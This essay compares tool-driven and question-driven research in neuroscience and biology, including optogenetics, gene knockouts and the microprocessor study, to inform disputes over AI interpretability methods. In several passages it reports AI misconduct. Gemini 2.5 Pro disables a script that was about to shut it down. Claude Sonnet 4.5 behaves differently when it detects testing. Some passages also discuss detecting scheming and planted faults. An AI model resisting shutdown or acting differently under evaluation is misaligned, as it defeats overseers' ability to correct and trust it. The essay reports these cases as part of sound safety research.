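# Tool-driven and question-driven science: what neuroscience and biology suggest for AI interpretability

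## The dispute and its terms

Interpretability is research that examines a trained neural network's internals to find out how it produces its outputs. Neural networks are the programs behind current AI systems. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until it does its job. Nobody sets these numbers by hand, and even the people who ran the training mostly don't know what they compute. Some researchers study this out of scientific interest, and many hope to catch dangerous behaviour that tests from the outside would miss.

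Interpretability researchers disagree about how to study AI systems. Some would first build general instruments, the equivalent of microscopes, that work on any network and serve many purposes. Others would start from a particular question or problem and use whatever method addresses it, however simple. Neuroscientists and biologists have faced the same choice for decades, and their history includes large public programmes. AI researchers now cite that history in arguing with one another.

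### Inside a network

A network consists of simple units, or neurons, in layers. In the plainest kind of network each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a number, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on therefore outputs

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The multipliers w are the weights, and b is a constant. Training sets both, and they stay fixed afterwards. The outputs are the activations, which change with each input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm and the activations as the data that the algorithm transforms step by step. Language models have more elaborate layers, but the distinction holds for them too.

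For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cars. It is in a middle layer of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and the researchers could read from its weights how it detects a car. The neuron computes a weighted sum over one area of the image. Windows in the upper part of that area and wheels in the lower part increase the sum, and when both are in place, it is large enough for the neuron to fire.

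In this example, "car" is a feature, meaning a pattern of activity inside a network that researchers take to represent one property of the input or output. The window, wheel and car detectors, together with the weights that link them, form a circuit, which is a small part of the network that does one identifiable job. Claims about circuits can be tested, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. The definition of a feature has become stricter over time. Olah and colleagues defined it as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, with the single neuron as the simplest case. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that strengthening or suppressing the pattern change what the network does.

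Most of a network is harder to interpret than the car neuron. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and in the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and explain it as a way to save neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so the network can store both on shared neurons and still tell them apart. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another but for exponentially many at nearly right angles, which allows a great deal of such sharing. Researchers then can't find the information about cars by reading neurons one by one, and need another method.

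Researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a chosen property from the network's activity. They would sort a few thousand photographs into those with a car and those without, record one layer's activations on each, and fit the classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it succeeds, the layer holds the information, though the network may not use it.

A steering vector tests causation more directly. A researcher could record a network's activations on an image of a street with a car, subtract its activations on the same street without the car, and add the difference, which is the steering vector, to the network's activations as it processes an image of an empty street. If the network now detects a car, the vector affects the output. The vector may also encode the car's shadow, so the result still needs checking. Researchers do the same with language models, using pairs of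 prompts.

Both methods depend on somebody having thought of cars beforehand. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does without that. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features. For an activity pattern h it finds

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a dictionary item, the items usually far outnumber the neurons, and nearly all the α are zero for any one image. On the layer that mixes cars with dogs, a successful SAE would return one item for cars and another for dogs. A person or a second AI model then looks at the images that activate each item and writes a label for it. The "≈" hides a remainder, the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to reproduce, and researchers dispute how much it matters.

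According to Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher using a probe starts with a role and looks for the component that fills it, while a researcher using an SAE works in the opposite direction, starting with components and looking for their roles. The SAE approach suits people who want a general-purpose instrument, because they don't have to choose a question in advance.

### Tools, questions and tasks

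Research is tool-driven when its next step depends on what a new instrument makes possible. The early microscope is a familiar example from biology. Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* collected drawings of what he had seen through the lens, including the first picture of a cell. In AI, Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team hoped SAEs would give a readable version of any activation in any model. Its next steps followed from the tool: running SAEs on larger models, improving their design, and reducing the part of each activation they failed to capture.

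In question-driven research, scientists start with something that needs explaining and choose methods to suit it. For example, neuroscientists have asked what holds the eye in place after it moves. According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, the accepted answer is a group of neurons that excite and inhibit one another in loops, forming a "line attractor", a continuous range of stable activity levels with one for each eye position.

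The same DeepMind team gives an example from neural networks. Its researchers wanted to know why the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a series of maths problems, had disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. They added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time. They ended the investigation there without looking at any activations, so on a strict definition this was hardly interpretability.

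Task-driven research starts from a practical problem with an external test of success. A drug for Parkinson's disease, for example, succeeds if it eases the symptoms, even if nobody can say how it works. How the drug L-DOPA works is a separate question, and the answer is that it raises the level of dopamine. An example in The Transmitter shows why the two need separating. L-DOPA has side effects, such as involuntary movements, that accompany the relief it brings. An algorithm could use these side effects alone to predict correctly which patients will improve, even though the side effects don't cause the improvement.

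For neural networks, the much-cited task is one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced in 2025. Its alignment tests for harmful or deceptive conduct found none in the new Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at detecting that it was being tested. A small team under Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and misbehaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. Google DeepMind treats this as a model proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. The goal here is to stop future, more capable models from behaving differently when they are being tested.

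These labels describe how researchers choose their next step, not what they end up producing, and more than one can apply to the same project. Lindsey's result looks like the solution to a task, yet by the DeepMind team's own account it began with someone wondering what would happen if one steered the model towards believing it was in real use. A task-driven group may also end up producing mainly tools. The DeepMind researchers now choose their work by proxy task, but still judge that the field's contributions to safety are "mostly about methodology". They reason that a fact about a present-day model, far from the systems they worry about, will seldom be useful in itself, whereas evidence that a method works may carry over. For example, two researchers under the team's supervision used SAEs to study why language models invent facts, and found dictionary items that respond to whether the model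 knows anything about a given person or thing. The team values this finding less for what it reveals about invented facts than as evidence that SAEs can uncover things nobody was looking for.

### From the 2020 call to the 2025 split

The dispute grew out of *Zoom In*, published in March 2020 by Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI. It asked what researchers would learn if they spent thousands of hours tracing the connections between single neurons, down to individual weights, and compared the moment to the arrival of the microscope. A research community formed around the idea, found that some neurons responded to several unrelated things, and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By mid-2024 it was applying them to models with billions of parameters. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the field was still far from most of its goals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and David Bau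 of Northeastern University were among the paper's 29 authors, but by the end of the year they were publicly arguing for different priorities. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering in favour of measurable problems on the way to safe AI. Leo Gao replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends full understanding as the aim. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) argued for long-term science without a practical purpose. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposed instead that researchers train AI assistants to do the interpreting.

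People in the field usually call the two main camps "pragmatic" and "ambitious". This division does not exactly match the one between tasks and tools. Gao aims to answer about as large a question as one could ask about a network, but the work is largely building general methods and scoring them on the field's own measures. Bau's curiosity is question-driven and belongs to neither camp.

The argument has continued through 2026. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has enough methods but lacks a standard for judging whether its findings help people make decisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that better instruments for observing features have widened the gap between seeing a feature and understanding the computation, a complaint neuroscientists will recognise.

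### What a precedent can show

A single historical case can refute a rule that claims to have no exceptions, such as the rule that research without a hypothesis never produces anything useful. It can also show how an instrument came to matter. Olah and colleagues point out that microscopes languished as scientific tools for around fifty years until Hooke's book appeared. Scientists seem to have needed a demonstration of what they could see with the instrument, as well as the instrument itself. One can check whether a similar mechanism is at work in another field.

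History is a poor basis for estimating the odds that a large scientific programme will succeed, because there have been few of them. If three out of four instrument-building programmes had succeeded, and they were independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 19% to 99%, which is close to no information. The programmes are also not independent, since later ones copy earlier ones.

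The cases that come to mind are also a poor sample. *Zoom In* lists moments when science "zoomed in" and a new field followed: cells, DNA, atoms, and subatomic particles. Such a list omits instruments that revealed a new level of detail but produced no new field, and without a count of those failures, nobody can say how often zooming in succeeds. Slow successes distort the record in the opposite direction, because they look like failures if judged too early. The microscope, for example, would have seemed a disappointment in its fortieth year of neglect.

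Retelling further weakens historical examples as evidence. Bau's argument rests on Galileo, who improved the new Dutch spyglass in 1609, showed the Venetian Senate distant ships through it, and then pointed it at the sky. In Bau's first version, Galileo turned to the sky out of plain curiosity. A reader objected that Galileo had long been wrestling with the great scientific questions of the day and hoped the telescope would shed light on them. Bau agreed and rewrote the paragraph. The episode can support any side of the dispute, depending on where the story starts. It is tool-driven if it starts with the spyglass, question-driven if it starts with Copernicus, and task-driven if it starts with the spectacle-makers who had learned to grind lenses because customers could not see well enough to read.

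Judging whether a programme was worth its cost requires comparing what it produced with what other scientists would have found with the same money. That comparison is the hardest evidence to get, because nobody can observe the alternative. Interpretability researchers can sometimes get closer to it than historians can, by testing methods on the same task. When the DeepMind team concluded that SAEs did not justify the field's level of investment, it could cite trials on concrete tasks. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of data, and they mostly did not. In the later Sonnet 4.5 case, SAEs did no better on the same problem than a steering vector that took little compute. The big programmes in biology offer few such tests. The nearest substitute is a target that a programme set before it began, because its founders could not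 adjust it afterwards to fit what they found.

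## The case for building instruments first

Scientists who favour instruments like to quote the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, for whom scientific progress "depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order". Brenner thought he had said this but couldn't remember where. *Life sentences* (Brenner, 2002) traces it through old papers to a talk in Basel on 20 March 1980, which his friend Miranda Robertson reported in *Nature* that June. Brenner's handwritten notes for the talk make the milder claim that progress depends on the "interplay" of techniques, discoveries and ideas, a word that the *Nature* version left out. He also complained in the notes that material resources and logistics seemed to count for more than ingenuity in parts of biology. His 2002 comment beside this passage, "Anybody for a large-scale genome-sequencing project?", suggests that he thought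 the complaint applied to genome sequencing.

The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar claim and gave numbers for it. In a talk that Rickard reproduces in *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, Dyson counted seven revolutions in five hundred years that began with a new concept, including those of Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein, and about twenty that began with a new tool. New concepts explain old things in new ways, while new tools reveal things that then need explaining. Nobody can check the count, because Dyson named only two of the twenty, Galileo's telescope and the use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of DNA. The DNA example is debatable, since Crick and Watson worked from other people's X-ray images and wanted the structure in order to learn how genes copy themselves. Dyson made the same count in a 1997 book, which, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Imagined Worlds*, argues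 for small science and against massive projects with political deadlines. Both men valued new tools, but neither was recommending large programmes to build them.

The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argues in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* that tools matter more in sciences that study more complex systems. Quantum theory deals well with one electron and two nuclei, but theorists have to approximate for larger molecules, and chemists have learned most of what they know about molecular structure by measuring it. If Jogalekar is right, instruments should bring progress on brains and large neural networks, because theory doesn't get far with either.

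### Bickle's account

The philosopher John Bickle developed this idea in detail for neuroscience. *Revolutions in Neuroscience* (Bickle, 2016) disputes the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which one theoretical framework replaces another after unexplained results pile up. Bickle argues that neuroscience has had revolutions since the 1950s, but that they depended "exclusively on the development of new experimental tools". His examples are electrodes fine enough to record from single neurons, the deletion of chosen genes in mice, the control of neurons with light, and brain imaging, though he is least sure about the last.

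Each tool starts from what Bickle calls a motivating problem, an experiment that researchers want to do but everyone agrees is impossible with existing tools, usually because several technical obstacles have to be overcome at once. It differs from Kuhn's unexplained results because researchers already know why the old tools fail.

The first hook experiments are the earliest published results that apply the tool to the cells or animals a field cares about and are relevant to something it studies. They surprise people because even insiders had thought success unlikely. Second-phase hook experiments then bring the tool to a wider audience, sometimes including the general public.

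### Controlling neurons with light

Optogenetics, the control of neurons with light, illustrates all of this. The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the fluid around it. When enough positive ions flow in to shrink this difference past a threshold, the neuron's own sodium channels open and it fires, sending an electrical pulse called an action potential along its length. Outside the eye, light normally plays no part in this process.

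According to *Cardiac optogenetics*, Nagel and colleagues showed in 2002 and 2003 that certain proteins in the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* are channels that open in response to light. One of them, channelrhodopsin-2, lets positive ions through under blue light, which makes a neuron containing it fire. Edward Boyden, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 in neurons grown in a dish, triggering action potentials with brief flashes. Other light-sensitive proteins let in negative chloride ions and keep a neuron from firing.

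To use the method in a living animal, researchers put the channel's gene into a harmless virus together with a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on only in certain types of cell. They inject the virus into one region of the brain and implant a light source there. The promoter and the injection site determine which neurons respond when researchers turn on the light.

No earlier tool offered both kinds of control. An electrode has good timing but excites whatever lies near its tip, and the neurons of interest are often scattered among others. A drug can act on a specific receptor, but it spreads into neighbouring tissue and takes time to wear off. Francis Crick had suggested in 1999 that light could be used instead, but this required a suitable protein, a way to get it into the right cells and a way to get light deep into the brain. Researchers had little reason to work on one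 of these without the other two. They also expected the currents through the algal channels to be tiny, in which case neurons might have needed so much foreign protein and such strong light that the treatment would damage them.

The dish experiment didn't bear on anything animals do, so by Bickle's criteria it was not yet a hook. The first hook came in 2007 from Adamantidis and colleagues in Deisseroth's laboratory. They used a virus to put channelrhodopsin-2 into the neurons of the mouse hypothalamus that produce hypocretin, a signalling molecule involved in wakefulness. Light woke these mice sooner, from both dreaming and deep sleep, than control mice whose virus lacked the channel gene. Pulses had this effect at rates above five a second but not at one a second. A drug that blocks one of hypocretin's receptors abolished the effect, which suggests that the neurons wake the animal by releasing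 hypocretin.

The second phase of experiments was about memory. Liu and colleagues (2012), in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory, used mice in which only strongly active neurons would make the light-sensitive channel, and only while a drug called doxycycline was absent from their food. They removed the drug and gave the mice a foot shock in an unfamiliar cage, which tagged the neurons in part of the hippocampus that were active as the fear memory formed. When they later shone light on those neurons in a second cage, where nothing bad had happened, the mice froze in fear. Ramirez and colleagues (2013) first tagged the neurons active in a safe cage, then reactivated them while shocking the mice somewhere else. When the mice were returned to the safe cage, they froze, although they had never been shocked there.

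Neuroscientists had long wanted an experiment like this. They could already show that certain neurons were active when a memory formed, and that interfering with those neurons impaired memory. They had far less evidence that activating the neurons was enough to produce the behaviour, because they had no good way to pick out the cells belonging to one memory. Optogenetics papers went from roughly 100 a year around 2010 to nearly 900 in the first half of 2015.

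Otchy and colleagues reported in 2015 that a sudden change in one group of neurons can disturb independent circuits downstream. So if manipulating neurons with light changes an animal's behaviour, that doesn't prove that those neurons normally produce the behaviour.

### The questions behind the tools

In *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, a direct reply to Bickle, Parker (2018) argues that neuroscientists' ideas did not change much as a result. When researchers used optogenetics to make mice drink by stimulating a small structure called the subfornical organ, press releases announced the discovery of the brain's drinking circuit, but scientists had linked that structure to drinking since at least 1970. The new finding was that it contains two populations of neurons with opposite effects. Parker regards the false-memory experiment, too, as an impressive test of an existing idea. Boyden,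 who helped invent optogenetics, has written that it had led to "no major paradigm shift in neuroscience".

Part of this disagreement is about the word "revolution". Parker follows Kuhn in requiring that a new concept replace an old, incompatible one, which hardly any tool does by itself. Bickle counts anything that made a lot of new work possible, and that includes nearly every successful tool. For someone deciding what to fund, it matters more whether the tool or the question came first, and Bickle's own example of gene deletion fits the thesis poorly on this point.

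By the late 1980s many neuroscientists suspected that memory depends on long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after intense activity. Morris (1989) tested this with AP5, a drug that blocks a receptor needed for LTP. Rats on the drug had trouble using landmarks around the room to learn the position of a platform hidden under cloudy water. When a flag marked the platform, they eventually did as well as untreated rats. But the receptor might have other functions, so blocking it could have impaired memory for reasons unrelated to LTP.

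Neuroscientists therefore needed a way to remove LTP without changing anything else. Mario Capecchi, at the University of Utah, had developed a technique for deleting single genes in mice and had used it on genes that guide development. Alcino Silva and colleagues (1992), also in Tonegawa's laboratory, used it to breed mice without α-CaMKII, an enzyme that acts after the receptor has opened. In slices of their brains, neurons signalled to each other normally, but LTP was mostly missing. The mice learned to reach the flagged platform but never found the hidden one as quickly as their littermates did.

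Five months later Seth Grant and colleagues, in Eric Kandel's laboratory, reported on four strains of mice, each lacking a different enzyme from the same family. Three strains had normal LTP and memory, and the fourth was impaired in both. The fourth strain also had an abnormally arranged hippocampus, so faulty development might have caused the memory problem. Later researchers dealt with this problem by restricting mutations to parts of the brain or switching them on with a drug in adult animals. Bickle counts several of these refinements as second-phase hooks.

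At every step here, a question about memory determined what the tool had to do: which gene to delete, which side effects would ruin the experiment, and what to improve next. Bickle describes a motivating problem as the need for a specific tool for a specific experimental purpose, and leaves open whether other tools were built first and put to use afterwards. His account is therefore good evidence for building a tool to answer a recognised question, but much weaker evidence for building general instruments and seeing what they reveal, as the more ambitious interpretability programmes propose.

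Bickle's cases, like the breakthroughs listed in *Zoom In*, are all acknowledged successes, so they don't show how likely a new tool is to succeed.

Bickle has since gone further, writing that new tools drive "everything else" in laboratory neurobiology. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, offers a counterexample from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes. The leading theory had been that its neurons represent the value of each option in a choice. From the early 2010s, a rival theory held that they represent the structure of the task the animal is in. Its proponents developed it without any new instrument, drawing on mathematics from computational learning theory and on lesion results, some decades old, that the value theory had trouble explaining.

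A good instrument can also fail to settle a dispute. The Golgi stain, which colours a few neurons completely and leaves their neighbours clear, was essential for finding out whether the nervous system consists of separate cells or one continuous network. But Parker notes that supporters of both views relied on it. Santiago Ramón y Cajal improved the stain, but in Parker's view he made the decisive advance by choosing young and simple tissue, where the anatomy was easier to follow.

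### Microscopes and brain scans for neural networks

Olah and colleagues' 2020 programme made the stronger bet. Their microscope comparison was a proposal to look at networks in fine detail first and let the things they saw become the subject of a new science. The standard they had in mind was strict. In the comments on a forum post about Olah's thinking by evhub (2019), *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a reader describes the goal as translating a network into code that people can read, even if the code ends up as long as the Linux operating system's core. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, suggested a test there: the readable version should be able to replace the original network without any loss of accuracy. Approximations didn't interest them. (The same discussion uses "microscope AI" for a different idea, in which the trained network is itself the instrument and people study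 it to learn about the world.)

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with its other weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again, much as a doctor monitors a patient. Amodei writes that Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

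A microscopist can report whatever is on the slide, but a scanner of this kind first has to be checked against known cases. Doctors can read MRI scans only because earlier researchers matched scans to diseases they had confirmed in other ways. Anthropic has tried something similar on a small scale. One team deliberately planted a fault in a model, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Faults that nobody planted are harder because there is no known answer to check against.

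### Gao's debugger

Leo Gao's December 2025 defence of full understanding compares it to a debugger. Without one, a programmer can look for a fault by adding commands that print a few values, running the program and guessing from the output. Each run gives a little information, and the picture that builds up may be misleading. A debugger pauses the program and lets the programmer inspect everything, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to have the same advantage where behaviour alone can't separate two explanations, for instance when it's unclear whether a model is secretly working against its developers.

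Gao's second argument is that the systems people worry about will probably differ a good deal from today's, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why the method works has a better chance of predicting the failure.

Gao answers the objection that tool-builders cannot tell whether they are making progress by describing two kinds of measurement. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers use it to predict when the feature will be active, replace the real values in the network with the predicted ones, and check whether the network still performs as well. To test a circuit, they disrupt everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and again check whether performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao sees this as room for improvement and wants the field to reward researchers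 for passing stricter tests, even when the circuits they find look no more impressive than earlier ones.

Gao illustrates progress by comparing his group's recent work with a circuit that other researchers published in 2022. That circuit explained how a small language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It contained more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. The explanation didn't cover the model's other main type of layer. Gao's group now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

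The two results aren't quite comparable, as Gao admits, because the group trained new models designed to be readable, forcing most of the weights to zero during training so that each neuron has few connections. The group's paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), has a fairer comparison. Across a set of simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. That is a solid gain, but much smaller than the contrast with 2022 suggests.

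The group also tested its circuits by deleting their few components, which severely damaged performance on the task. In the opposite test, the researchers kept the circuit and replaced the activity of everything else with its average over general text. This is stricter than earlier work, which averaged over examples of the task itself and so preserved whatever information all the examples share.

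Gao conceded that a random neuron or connection in a sparse model was much harder to understand than one from the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. These models are still small. Gao doesn't expect the method to work directly on the largest models, but hopes that fully understanding GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach researchers how to approach GPT-2.

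A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal makes sense, arguing that no person could hold all the detail of a large network in mind. Answering even one question about the network with certainty would be no easier, since a hidden structure anywhere in it might make the answer wrong. The commenter had also become less hopeful about getting answers that are merely more reliable than those of simpler methods. Networks can compensate when researchers remove a part, and some components push against the correct output, so it is hard to say what any one part contributes. The commenter added that a researcher who aims only for more reliable answers might as well be called pragmatic, but liked most of the research Gao was defending and wanted it to continue.

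The objection is convincing against full understanding as an end point, but weaker against the work itself. Programmers use debuggers every day on software that no single person understands, because they can look up the part they need. So Gao's analogy is a better argument for an instrument that can answer many questions than for complete understanding.

In Bickle's terms, sparse circuits have a motivating problem but no hook experiment yet. Researchers have learned what the method finds in models built to suit it, but they have not yet used it to settle a disputed question about a model that people use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes one possible way to get there by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. Gao suggests doing this for a narrow part of a model's behaviour,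 and scheming would be an obvious part to try.

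## The case for starting from questions

Neuroscientists who study behaviour have opposed Bickle's view that new tools drive neuroscience. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues accept that a tool such as optogenetics can show that certain neurons cause a behaviour, but deny that this explains how the brain produces it. They want researchers to usually analyse the behaviour before looking for the neurons. They think powerful techniques have led neuroscientists to replace a hard question with an easier one, usually without noticing.

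### From behaviour to neurons

Krakauer and colleagues compare the brain to a computer. The question of how the brain produces a behaviour is about the software, meaning the steps of the processing, but electrodes and light-sensitive channels act on the hardware.

However, steps and hardware don't match up one to one. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can take part in several behaviours. A laboratory task may be so artificial that it evokes activity the animal never uses in ordinary life. So when an experimenter silences some neurons and a behaviour disappears, the experimenter learns that this animal needed those neurons under those conditions, but not what the neurons compute. Neuroscientists often write that such a circuit "underlies" or "mediates" the behaviour, but these words, which Krakauer and colleagues call filler verbs, only restate the result.

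Their last premise comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Marr thought it much harder to work out the procedure from the parts than from the problem, and compared studying perception through neurons to studying flight through feathers. Bats fly without feathers, and a person who had only seen an ostrich feather would have no reason to suspect that flight exists. If Marr was right, experiments on neurons need a hypothesis about the procedure, and behaviour is the best source for one.

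The clearest of their examples is how a barn owl locates a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier. In 1948 Jeffress proposed a way to turn this difference into a direction, using a row of neurons that each receive a signal from both ears and fire only if the two signals arrive together. A neuron therefore fires when

t(left) + d(left) = t(right) + d(right)

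where t is the time at which the sound reaches an ear and d is the time the signal takes to travel from that ear to the neuron. The delays differ along the row, so each neuron responds to one direction. Experimenters later found such delay lines and coincidence detectors in the owl's brain, largely as Jeffress had predicted. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone working this out from recordings and anatomy alone.

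Gerbils also locate sounds, but they use a different procedure and a different circuit from owls. Krakauer and colleagues take this as confirmation that one behaviour can have several mechanisms. But it also shows a limit of behavioural analysis, because researchers had to examine the animals' brains to learn that they do it differently.

Another example is slow movement in Parkinson's disease. Doctors knew that losing dopamine slows patients down, but not why. Behavioural experiments on patients, published in 2007, suggested that they had lost some of their unconscious motivation to move fast. Other researchers then designed similar experiments for mice, found cells whose activity rose and fell with the vigour of a movement, and reduced that vigour by suppressing the cells with light.

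Marr had once taken the opposite approach, trying to work out from the wiring of the cerebellum how people correct errors in their movements. Neuroscientists have since learned a good deal about the cerebellum's role in these corrections. But careful behavioural experiments showed that people use several kinds of learning at once, including deliberate strategies, a finding nobody would have reached by studying that one circuit.

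Krakauer and colleagues chose these cases to make a point, just as Bickle chose his, so the cases can't show how often behaviour-first research succeeds. Tools also played an important part in them, since the mouse experiment depended on optogenetics. The cases do support studying behaviour before mechanism. Genetics, an example the paper takes from Richard Dawkins, is a good precedent, because biologists inferred dominance, linkage and mutation from outward evidence long before anyone knew what a gene was made of.

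### A radio and a microprocessor

The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik had made a related complaint fifteen years earlier. Scientists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, yet Lazebnik felt that the field understood the process less and less. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

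They would buy many working radios of the same type, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would discover that the music stops without a long metal rod, and would name it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory would find that some radios play well without the rod but need a piece of graphite. The two laboratories would disagree until someone noticed the switch that determines which of the two parts the radio uses.

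This catalogue would be enough to fix a radio with a burnt-out part. It would not help if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because they would look normal and be connected correctly. An engineer could fix that radio too, which Lazebnik attributes to the language engineers use. Circuit diagrams follow fixed rules and include quantities such as capacitance, so engineers can calculate what a device should do, whereas biologists draw arrows between proteins. Lazebnik therefore recommends formal modelling, which is not quite the same as starting from a question. Lazebnik also passes on a senior colleague's advice for people in a field that is stuck, which includes learning to make good tools.

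Jonas and Kording (2017) turned the joke into an experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, accurately enough to simulate it running games. Jonas explained in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that people understand this chip at every level, which isn't true of anything in biology. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers. The researchers could therefore check whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how it works.

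They used three games as the chip's "behaviours": *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing. To imitate brain damage, they jammed each transistor on in turn and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The transistors needed for only one game do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, which happened to matter for that game and not for the others, but a careless neuroscientist might conclude that some of them are *Donkey Kong* transistors.

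The other analyses also produced results that looked like findings about real brains. Some transistors switched more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, much as a neuron in the visual system might. But none of the transistors examined was directly involved in setting the brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms, but these were only by-products of the computation. An algorithm that sorts cells by their connections divided the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one type.

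A few results were correct. Jonas and Kording tested whether activity in one area helps to predict later activity in another, a method known as Granger causality. This correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic go. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran *Pitfall*. When the researchers compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

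Jonas and Kording think the games were part of the problem, because each one used many of the chip's functions at once. The lesions would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. A theory would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. The methods were also not designed to find a hierarchy, in which transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders make up larger units.

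An obvious objection is that brains differ from chips. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and can often make up for the loss of a neighbour. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of part and does the same thing every time, and researchers can record or change anything in it. The same is largely true of a trained neural network. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* mentions a more awkward difference, that nobody knows whether the brain can be described as a hierarchy of modules. If it can't, the methods failed on the chip by a standard that doesn't apply to brains.

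Krakauer and colleagues cite the study to support their argument, but they object that the researchers never asked a good question. Ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing hardly count as behaviour, and the researchers had no hypothesis about what the chip was doing. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start with how the game's figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does.

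The point about the missing hypothesis is fair, and Jonas and Kording say much the same. But studying the game might not have worked either. The same chip runs all three games, and they differ in the programs it reads from memory. A person could learn a lot about *Donkey Kong* by studying the game without finding out how the chip decodes an instruction. Nobody has tried this, so the experiment is good evidence that these analyses fail without a hypothesis, but it is no evidence that starting from behaviour would have succeeded. The experiment also depended on an instrument-style project, because the simulation required the complete wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording now recommend the chip as a test for new methods of analysis, because the right answer is known.

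In 2010, the cancer researchers Robert Weinberg and Todd Golub argued over whether hypotheses or data should come first. Nurse calls for more ideas in *Biology must generate ideas as well as data* (2021), but he defends collecting data without a hypothesis as a first step. He repeats Brenner's warning that biologists are "drowning in a sea of data and starving for knowledge", and writes that it would have been a pity if Darwin had measured the beaks of finches and stopped there. He recommends that the people who develop new methods work closely on biological problems, so that the questions influence which data they collect.

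### North Stars and proxy tasks

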